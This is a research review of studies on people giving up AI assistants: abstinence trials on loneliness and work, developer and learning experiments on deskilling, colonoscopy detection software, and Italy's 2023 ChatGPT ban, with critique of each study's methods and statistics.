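Social media trials have produced estimates of habit and recovery, but these may not apply to AI assistants, and few researchers have checked. Only two published studies appear to have followed regular users who agreed to go without any AI assistant. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, social contact and hours of work in a randomised trial of 625 Americans. A much smaller diary study in South Korea recorded how ten heavy users coped at work.

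### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Dora Zhao, who led the American trial, told Dolan (2026) for *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that her team had earlier studied people who use AI for companionship, a small fraction of all use, and now wanted to study everyday tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in participants' past conversations, so few of them were giving up an AI companion.

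Zhao and colleagues ran their trial from May to July 2026. All participants used ChatGPT as their main assistant, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and browsed mainly in Chrome. The researchers asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Participants earned $80 for abstaining for the full two weeks or $5.71 for the single day, the same daily rate. They could earn another $22.25 by completing the surveys, including eleven short daily ones.

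The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group. The margins of error are calculated from the published p-values, which give the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Outcome during the break | Effect in SD | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | ±0.09 |
| Social support | 0.10 | ±0.08 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | ±0.15 |
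| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | ±0.14 |
| Social interactions per day | 0.15 | ±0.11 |
| Time spent socialising per day | 0.13 | ±0.14 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | ±0.16 |

Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

During the two-week break, the gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened by 0.024 SD a day. The gap averaged 0.13 SD, so if it widened steadily, it went from close to zero at the start to almost 0.3 SD by the end.

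Zhao and colleagues think that an assistant replaces some of the help people would otherwise get from each other. At the end of the break, they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience. In 7.7% of the answers, which would be about twenty people, participants said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

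The researchers also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness came from changes in people's social lives one week into the break. Extra time spent socialising accounted for 0.025 SD (about a quarter of the total effect), and greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for 0.054 SD (about half). These estimates are less reliable than the main result because random assignment determined who took the long break, but not who socialised more during it. People who felt less lonely for some other reason may have become more sociable.

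People with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely than newer users did, but the time they usually spent on AI each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become a bigger part of people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

### The two weeks after the break

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered a follow-up survey. Those who had taken the two-week break reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. Among the 326 who also shared their ChatGPT records, the two-week group spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before the trial, or five minutes less a day, but this change was not significantly different from the one-day group's.

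The records vary so much between people that the margin of error for time spent is nearly eight times the estimated difference, so they neither confirm nor rule out the drop participants described. After the 2018 Facebook trial, self-reports also showed a larger fall in use than phone records did.

The records also show no surge of postponed requests, though a small one could easily go undetected. Someone who normally uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day would forgo 210 minutes of use in two weeks. If a fifth of that time is for tasks that can wait, the backlog is 42 minutes, about as large as the uncertainty that Zhao and colleagues give for the average change. A two-week total would also hide a brief rise in use on the first morning back.

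Loneliness was still lower in the two-week group at the follow-up, by 0.16 SD. This is hard to explain if AI use itself crowds out human contact, because the groups seemed to be using ChatGPT about equally again, so the gap should have started to close. Perhaps the two-week group kept up their new habit of asking friends for help, or still used AI less but the records were too noisy to show it.

Another possibility is that people who completed a two-week "detox" simply judged their lives more kindly. At the follow-up, they reported feeling more competent and more in control of their own choices (0.18 SD each), though neither difference had been significant when the break ended.

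### How firm is the loneliness result?

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimate more precise, but it is still only just significant by the usual test. With this margin of error, an estimate had to be about 0.09 SD or more to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant result from the trial would overstate it by at least three-quarters.

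Before the trial, the researchers registered loneliness and emotional state as two separate predictions, so they did not adjust for having tested both. This is defensible, but a standard adjustment for two tests would raise the p-value from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the 0.05 threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also changed their analysis. They had registered a plan to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for each person's starting score. The published estimate instead uses all the surveys taken during the break and adjusts for demographics. They report that a version of the planned comparison, weighted to account for drop-out, gave estimates of similar size and direction. That version uses only one survey taken after the break began, so its margin of error is probably wider, and an effect of 0.10 SD might not be significant.

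In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. If the one-day group had finished at the higher rate, it would have had 37 more people. By a rough calculation, loneliness would need to have fallen about 0.7 SD more among those 37 than in the rest of their group to cancel the effect entirely, which seems unlikely. But a difference of less than 0.1 SD would be enough to make the result non-significant.

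Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own social lives. In the 2018 Facebook trial, people who took the break said they spent more time with friends but could not name significantly more friends they had met. Zhao and colleagues asked for daily counts of people, which are probably more reliable than general impressions, but they could not check the counts independently. OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no say in the design or publication, and it is unlikely to have wanted this result.

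A French trial that added AI conversations instead of removing them offers some independent support. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a plan to have half of a panel talk to an AI tool about personal matters every day for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that the conversations may have made those who had them lonelier. A sample of this size is large enough to detect effects well below 0.10 SD.

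The French result makes it more plausible that AI can displace human contact, but it provides little evidence about practical tasks such as tidying up a spreadsheet, which differ from talking to a chatbot about a quarrel with one's sister. Fréget and colleagues also planned to ask how much people would want to be paid to give up personal use of AI for a week. If a month of daily conversations raised that price, that would suggest habit formation.

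### Who agreed to stop, and what they gave up

Zhao and colleagues do not state what share of users refused to abstain for $40 a week, but it can be estimated from their recruitment figures. They screened 7,900 people and seem to give 2,895 as the number willing to accept the payment, which would mean that 63% refused. But their wording is ambiguous, and 2,895 could instead be the number who met the other criteria, of whom 1,250 were also willing, which would mean that 57% refused.

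Both figures are much higher than the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would suggest. On that survey's demand curve, only about 31% of users would refuse $80 to go without AI for a month, and this trial offered the same sum for half as long. Some of the gap arises because the trial recruited daily users, who ask for more money than occasional ones. People may also have disliked the idea of installing software that checked their account. But paid survey-takers had a reason to agree, since doing so could lead to more paid work. Daily users may therefore be even more reluctant than these figures suggest.

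If 60% refused and would each have become just 0.07 SD lonelier during a break, the average effect on all regular users would be zero.

Most participants kept to the rules. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group abstained fully. Of everyone assigned to the two-week break, 70% were confirmed to have abstained fully. Compliance was still far higher than in the mobile internet trial, where only a quarter kept the block on for ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis includes people who lapsed, so the effect of complete abstention could be a little larger, about 0.12 SD if those who lapsed got no benefit.

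But participants could easily cheat. The extension could detect messages only on their ChatGPT accounts, so the researchers relied on people to admit using anything else, such as Gemini on a phone, even though admitting it could lose them $80.

The break also left some AI in place, because the extension blocked assistants' websites but would not have removed the AI summaries in Google's search results or the writing tools in a word processor. A more complete suspension would have been more noticeable to participants.

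### Hours worked and work done

Although people worked about as long without AI, the surveys did not measure how much they got done.

The estimate of working time is also imprecise. If working time varies between participants with an SD of three hours a day, the margin of error runs from about 37 minutes less work a day to about 20 minutes more. In the survey series that Nordqvist describes, generative AI saves the average worker who uses it a little under two hours a week, or about 17 minutes a day over a seven-day week. Participants could have made up all of that time by working longer without the trial detecting it.

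### Four working days without AI in South Korea

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how people worked without AI assistants. The researchers recruited eleven South Koreans who used AI frequently and relied on it for practical tasks, then excluded one who did not follow the rules. The other ten were six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Nine were aged 22 to 26.

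Participants agreed to avoid AI for four working days in a row in exchange for about $48 each. Those who struggled could install software to block it, including an extension that hides AI in Google's results. Whenever participants wanted to use an assistant, they wrote down what they would have asked, how stressed they felt and how they would manage instead. Each then gave an interview of about an hour.

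Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. The English teacher needed much longer to find materials, and either rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. The DJ gave up searching for information about equipment because it was taking too long. Some people found ordinary web searches tiresome because they were used to describing what they wanted instead of trying different keywords.

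Others lowered their standards or put work off. A computer science student who always had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they didn't have to be perfect. She also postponed tasks until after the study, while a student in biological engineering gave up on organising some information. A questionnaire on mood or working hours would miss most of this, because a student who sends a clumsier email may still feel fine and finish at the usual time.

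Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help. One worried about being a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. But some did ask, and two found people more helpful than AI. An electrical engineering student thought that if the break lasted a year, people would talk to each other more.

This reluctance is compatible with the increase in social contact that Zhao and colleagues found. In their trial, the gap in socialising seems to have started near zero and widened over two weeks, so people may need longer than four days to get used to asking. Cultural differences and the Korean participants' unusually heavy reliance on AI could also help explain the difference.

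Oh and colleagues also found benefits. Some participants understood their work better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and several felt that the results were more their own. Having time for fewer tasks also made people think about which ones mattered. The computer science student became more certain that she could leave coding to AI, because she was a researcher and not a developer. Reflecting on their AI use during a break therefore won't necessarily make people want to use it less.

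All ten said relying on AI had held back their skills. The junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". The biological engineering student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment due, since she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. Some professional developers have similarly declined to take part in research that required working without AI.

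Her comment suggests a kind of selection that payment thresholds don't measure. The same person might accept $40 to give up an assistant for a quiet week but refuse $400 for the week before an exam. Volunteers can choose a convenient time to stop, or drop out if an urgent task comes up, whereas a suspension could begin the night before a deadline.

### What ten volunteers can show

A study of ten people can show that a reaction occurs and how it comes about, and it is likely to pick up common reactions. If one heavy user in five would postpone work, a random group of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one in twenty would lose a client, the chance falls to 40%. The Korean study found no disasters, but this is weak evidence that they are rare.

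The study by Oh and colleagues also cannot show how common each reaction is, because they selected people partly for their dependence on AI. It is unsurprising that these people described themselves as dependent. If the researchers had chosen ten users at random and all ten had said that AI had weakened their skills, the true share among such users would probably be at least 74%.

The method also shaped the answers. Participants had to write at least five diary entries a day, and the 200 entries that Oh and colleagues collected are exactly that minimum, so the total doesn't show how often people felt the urge to use AI. The researchers also asked participants every evening to describe any benefits and difficulties, which gave even those who had barely noticed a benefit a reason to think of one. The postponed emails and overtime are more convincing because they are things people did rather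 than feelings a question might have prompted.

### Unfinished research and personal accounts

In the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, participants spend about two weeks going through four phases: normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block, and a return to normal use. The first block could show how often people bypass it, and comparing the two could show whether a full block is more stressful. Participants also do thinking tasks during five laboratory visits while sensors record their brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size.

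The researchers plan to measure productivity, which Zhao and colleagues did not. They are no longer recruiting but do not appear to have published results. If all participants go through the phases in the same order, the researchers will need to separate the effects of losing AI from those of practice, since people usually do better on a test the fifth time they take it.

Individuals have also tried giving up AI and written about it. A student who stopped for a working week wrote in The Dartmouth (2026) that the temptation had practically disappeared by Thursday. But classmates were still using AI, and the student noticed a gap in output and felt at risk of falling behind. A teacher wrote in Edutopia (2025) that he gave up generative AI for a month after he saw a train passenger drop an earphone between the seats and his first instinct was to ask ChatGPT how to get it out.

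Neither account can show how most people would react, but the student's describes competitive pressure that a university-wide suspension would have eased.

### Differences from breaks from social media

At first sight, the results resemble the small gains that paid volunteers reported after leaving Facebook. At the follow-up, the two-week group's emotional state was 0.08 SD better, with a margin of error of about 0.14 SD either way. This isn't a clear effect on mood, but it is consistent with the 0.06 SD effect in the 2020 Facebook trial, and the AI trial was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

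The social gains may have different causes, however. Leaving Facebook mainly frees time. Giving up an assistant frees the time spent typing requests, but it can also make tasks take longer, as the Korean participants found. If Zhao and colleagues are right, people who gave up assistants had more contact with others partly because they needed help. That might also explain why the effect on socialising grew over two weeks, while the effect of leaving Facebook on well-being did not grow over four weeks.

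A suspension could make this effect stronger or weaker. In the American trial, participants turned to friends and colleagues who still had their own assistants. If everyone lost access, those helpers would work more slowly themselves and get more requests for help. But people might feel less embarrassed about asking if nobody could get an instant answer from AI.

The clearest difference from giving up Facebook is that the work people leave undone without an AI assistant can affect others. A month off Facebook mostly affects the person who gives it up, but when a bookkeeper without her assistant sends invoices a week late, her employer gets paid late.

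## Experiments that take tools away from workers and learners

When a bookkeeper loses her AI assistant, her employer can lose output in two ways. She takes longer on invoices because she has to draft them herself, and if she is out of practice, she may take even longer than she did before she had the assistant. She may also now dislike the work, which harms her even if she does it well.

Suppose she would send 20 invoices a day if she had never used an assistant, 30 with one, and 18 after losing it. Her total loss of 12 is then the sum of two parts:

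tool's contribution + decline in unaided performance = (30 − 20) + (20 − 18)

If the assistant had taught her something and she could now send 23 unaided, the second part would be −3 and the total loss only 7. Researchers measure the first part by comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. They need to compare people who have lost the tool with people who never had it to measure the second.

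### Email and search engines

Researchers took useful tools away from people long before ChatGPT. In *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons*, Mark, Voida and Cardello (2012) watched 13 volunteers at a large American research organisation work normally for three days, then cut them off from email for five. Software filed new messages out of sight, and the volunteers agreed not to send any, though they could still read old ones.

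Without email, the volunteers kept a computer window open for 132 seconds on average before switching, up from 76. All of them talked to colleagues more, in person or by phone. Mark and colleagues also conclude that stress fell, but they had usable heart-rate data from only seven people, the change was just short of statistical significance, and the volunteers' ratings of their own workload didn't change.

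Most of the volunteers felt cut off, and one said that going without email "isolates you as the one person" who isn't connected. Their colleagues found it somewhat harder to get information, although this result was also not statistically significant. One scientist's superiors normally emailed him urgent tasks. They could have phoned him instead, but the tasks stopped, so perhaps few had been urgent. Most volunteers dreaded the inbox waiting for them but found it easier to clear than they had expected.

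Mark and colleagues did not measure output, so participants may have been less productive during their calmer week. *A Day without a Search Engine* (Chen, Jeon and Kim, 2010), however, measured what a tool contributes. The researchers turned real search queries into 305 questions and recruited 244 people, half to search for answers and half to observe and keep logs. Some searchers used the web and others used a university library, and the researchers paid all of them according to the quality of their answers.

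Web searchers answered 99.7% of the questions, and library searchers answered 90.2%. When both found an answer, the search took 7 minutes on the web and 22 in the library. Independent raters judged the sources about equally good overall.

The 15-minute difference is too low in one respect, because the library group started out in a library and could consult a librarian. Chen and colleagues also dropped about 40% of the original queries, many of which had no offline equivalent, such as looking for a particular website. The figure is too high in another respect, because many people who search when an answer takes a few minutes to find wouldn't bother if it took 22 minutes.

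### Developers who had to do some tasks by hand

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice asked experienced open-source developers to do some of their programming without AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first.

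Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. The trial covered more than 800 tasks. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
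| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If AI cuts the time for a task by 18%, the task takes 22% longer without it. For the new developers, it would take only 4% longer. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

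Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, for an average saving of 26%. If she keeps those two out of the trial because she might have to do them without AI, the trial will record a saving of 10%. A developer who refuses to join because most of her tasks are like those two won't appear in the data. Both kinds of refusal bias the measured speedup downwards.

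When developers hold tasks back before random assignment, the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submit, but leaving assigned tasks unfinished can bias it. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up mainly on slow tasks, the ones they completed without AI would be easier than the ones they completed with it, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

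### What the refusals mean

The refusals are also evidence of how developers feel about losing AI, but the pay cut makes them hard to interpret. A developer who wanted $80 an hour to do half her tasks without AI would have joined the first trial and refused the second, even if her opinion of AI hadn't changed. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that lower pay probably contributed. The second trial had no group offered $150 an hour, so it can't show how much each factor mattered.

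METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so it would be an overstatement to say that developers now refuse to work without AI. The 57 who joined agreed to do about half of their submitted tasks without it, and those who held tasks back did so only for some. The people who declined were turning down a research study, and most of them would presumably keep working without AI if their income depended on it.

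The refusals do show that some developers dislike working without AI. One said that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Developers who feel this way can still work without AI, but their employers may have to pay them more or accept more complaints.

### How much of a developer's output depends on AI?

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If that means a month's salary, someone earning $10,000 a month would give up $2,900, about 250 times the median price of $11.48 in the general survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

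METR calls this evidence weak. An AI model estimated participants' salaries from their employers and locations, and some participants offered more than their estimated pay. Employees also receive only part of the value of the work they do with AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and those who did may have been unusually keen on the tools. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that participants will lose access for a month, and asking employers for a price too. Participants would then be making a choice with real consequences, about almost the same loss that a suspension would cause.

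The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People may overestimate both, since developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. But the gap between speed and value would exist even if both answers were accurate, because people take on different tasks once AI makes some of them cheap. In a separate note, METR (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions,

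speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

Old tasks are what someone would do in a day without AI, and new tasks are what they choose to do with it. METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each taking an hour. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour, so she writes four documents and eight pull requests.

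Her old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a speedup of 50%. If the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

In the same example, taking AI away lowers the value of her day from 5.66 to 4, or by 29%. If she had estimated the loss from how much longer her current work would take without AI, she would have expected to lose a third.

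The difference grows as AI gets better. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time a pull request takes from five hours to one. The engineer's new tasks would take three times as long without AI, which suggests a loss of 67%. But the value of her day would fall by only 55%, because she would still write four documents a day and cut her pull requests from 4 to 0.8, instead of cutting both by two-thirds.

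This assumes she can rearrange her day at once. If she has already promised the larger number of pull requests when a suspension begins, her loss will be closer to the higher figure until she can renegotiate. People with flexible work could therefore lose less per day in a long suspension than in a short one.

The loss could be much greater for the heaviest users. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. If so, they would lose over half of that output without the agents. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

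### Ten minutes of help, then none

The developer trials compare work with and without AI, but they don't show whether using AI makes people worse at working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants solved problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, while others worked alone. After about ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided.

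The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". They could also skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
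| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI, because the assistant could solve the problems for people who couldn't do fractions. By a rough calculation, the AI group kept about 44 people who would have been excluded if they had worked alone. If those 44 solved one in ten of the final problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 72%, almost the same as the 74% in the comparison group.

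In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared and excluded people based on that score, which removed similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The 6-point gap, about one fewer correct answer for every six people, is the more trustworthy estimate for fraction problems.

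These gaps reflect both lower ability and lower effort. If people would otherwise have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half the gap in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. That would be the third kind of cost, a dislike of the work, which then lowers performance. It may matter less in a job, where skipping an invoice has consequences.

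In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints and 89% among those who hadn't used the assistant. People chose whether and how to use the assistant, so these differences don't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. The groups had similar scores on the easy problems at the start, but those who avoided the assistant may have been more determined.

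The paper has since passed peer review. Grace Liu, its first author, told Live Science that AI may remove the "productive struggle that builds skill over time" (*10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*). A session of about 15 minutes can't test that, because it is too short for adults to forget how fractions work, and the researchers tested people only immediately after removing the assistant. These experiments therefore can't show whether people who lose an assistant have a lasting problem or just need a little time to get going again.

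### When some of the benefit remains

Other trials have found that people who have used AI do better even when they no longer have it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Roughly half could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without it.

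Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). Graders rated their second essays 0.24 SD better. Both groups spent about the same time studying, but the AI group spent a little less of that time writing and more reading and searching.

Contractor and Reyes found that the benefit lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Most AI users had it explain things at least some of the time, and only 9% used it purely to do the work. If about 105 students could use AI and 70% of them did, that 9% is about seven people, too few to say much about the effect of delegating everything.

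In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a task closer to office work. Participants had to read an email from a fictional boss, work out from several documents what had gone wrong in a business, and write a reply. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among the more educated.

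Participants then had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details without the assistant. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated among them did 0.17 SD better. So this group kept some benefit, but it was small compared with what AI had added while they had it. For workers like these, most of the harm from a suspension would probably come from losing the tool's help rather than from any loss of skill.

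The best evidence from a real workplace comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. Cruces and colleagues report that the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% or more among novices.

When the assistant failed, agents had to answer customers without its suggestions. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used these outages to see what agents had learned from working with it. Agents still worked faster during outages than they had before they got the assistant. Suppose an agent resolved 20 issues a day before the assistant arrived, 23 with it and 22 during an outage. The outage would reduce her output by one issue a day, rather than by the three she had gained with the assistant.

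Outages have an advantage over trials with volunteers because agents can't choose a quiet day to go without the assistant. But outages are usually short, and agents who remember the assistant's suggestions after a day may forget them within a month. Agents also improve with experience, so a fair estimate needs a comparison with colleagues who have worked just as long without the assistant.

### Doctors who lose detection software

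Studies in medicine provide evidence on people who had mastered a skill before AI arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

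Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it, covering 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced Polish endoscopists. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, some patients were worse off than if their doctor had never used AI.

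However, Sánchez considers this a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because the patients or their care may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The two groups of patients did differ in ways that affect detection, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both should have if doctors had become less skilled.

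*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software. The study measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Colonoscopies with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
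|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

When the inexperienced doctors lost the software, their detection rate fell back to roughly where it had started, but no lower. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before AI to after it in either group. The inexperienced group's unadjusted average shows them keeping over half of their gain, but it is misleadingly high because three of the seven, all with low detection rates, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the final phase.

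This trial is just large enough to show that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, though a somewhat smaller one is possible. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, where the odds are the share of procedures with a detection divided by the share without. For the Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

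Both results could be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. They also lost it completely and may have adjusted to working without it, while the Polish doctors still had AI for some procedures.

### Why the results on skill conflict

| Experiment | Did pay depend on results? | Test without AI | Result compared with people who had no AI |
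|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | No | New problems, immediately | 6 points lower |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | No | New problems, immediately | 13 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | Same topic, a week later | 4 points higher |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated adults | Yes | Same business case, immediately | 0.17 SD higher |

One reason for the conflict is that the final tests measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether people could carry out a procedure on new problems. The comparison group had just practised it on about a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, which an AI tutor can explain well. Cruces and colleagues asked about a case that participants had already worked through with AI, so a good answer shows that they understood that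 case but doesn't show that they could solve another.

Incentives may also matter. Participants who had nothing to gain from a correct answer did worse after losing AI, while those who were paid for good work did as well or better. No experiment here varied payment while keeping the task the same, so incentives are only a possible explanation. If that explanation is right, most employees would perform better during a suspension than Liu and colleagues' results suggest.

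How people use AI also seems to matter, though the evidence is mostly correlational. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse after the researchers removed it, though weaker participants probably ask for more help to begin with. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that discouraging people from simply taking answers may protect what they learn. The researchers add that in earlier studies, assistants that gave hints instead of answers prevented losses but did not make people better than those who had no AI.

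The same tool can help some people and not others. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another experiment they cite, developers who had AI help with a new programming library scored much lower on a later unaided test. Someone who already knows the job can learn from a good draft, but a beginner may have nothing to compare it with.

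Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing AI, whereas Pedersen and colleagues averaged doctors' results over the months after removal. If the Norwegian doctors did worse for a week and then recovered, those averages would barely show it, even though a suspension of a few days would fall entirely within that week.

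## Bans and outages: what happened to output

A ban or an outage cuts off everyone who depends on the service, including developers who would have turned down METR's trial and students with an exam the next morning. Studies of these events therefore aren't limited to people who volunteered to give up AI. But people aren't randomly assigned to groups, so researchers have to find a fair comparison.

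### Comparing two changes

The usual solution is a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much people who lost a service changed with how much similar people who kept it changed over the same period. Suppose developers in Italy lose an assistant in April while those in France keep it, and researchers count their commits, which are saved changes to a project's code:

| Average commits a month | Before the ban | During the ban |
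|---|---|---|
| Italian developers | 50 | 42 |
| French developers | 40 | 36 |

Italian output fell by 8 commits. French output also fell, by 4, perhaps because of Easter. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two changes:

(42 − 50) − (36 − 40) = −4

Researchers can also compare percentage changes. French output fell to 90% of its earlier level. If Italian output had fallen by the same percentage, it would have been 45, but it was 42, which is 6.7% lower.

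Both versions assume that without the ban, Italian and French output would have changed in parallel. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two countries' output moved together in earlier weeks. If Italians took a longer Easter holiday that year, researchers would wrongly attribute the drop in commits to the ban.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

In March 2023 a security fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations, and Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March and restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for users to keep their data out of training. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), no press report had warned of the ban, so few people can have prepared for it.

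In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the ban's effect on 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They followed public projects from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it, and matched Italians with French and Portuguese developers who had similar profiles and past activity. They measured productivity by adding together commits, new projects and pull requests, but commits make up 90% of the Italian total.

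Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ChatGPT ban, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. They also started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though this result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Productivity returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was available again.

The weekly estimates show where the 6.4% comes from. The table averages some of them to save space.

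| Period | Italian productivity compared with the last week before the ban |
|---|---|
| 5 to 8 weeks before the ban | +4% |
| 1 to 4 weeks before | −1% |
| First week of the ban | −8% |
| Second week | −3% |
| Third week | −1% |
| Fourth week | −7% |
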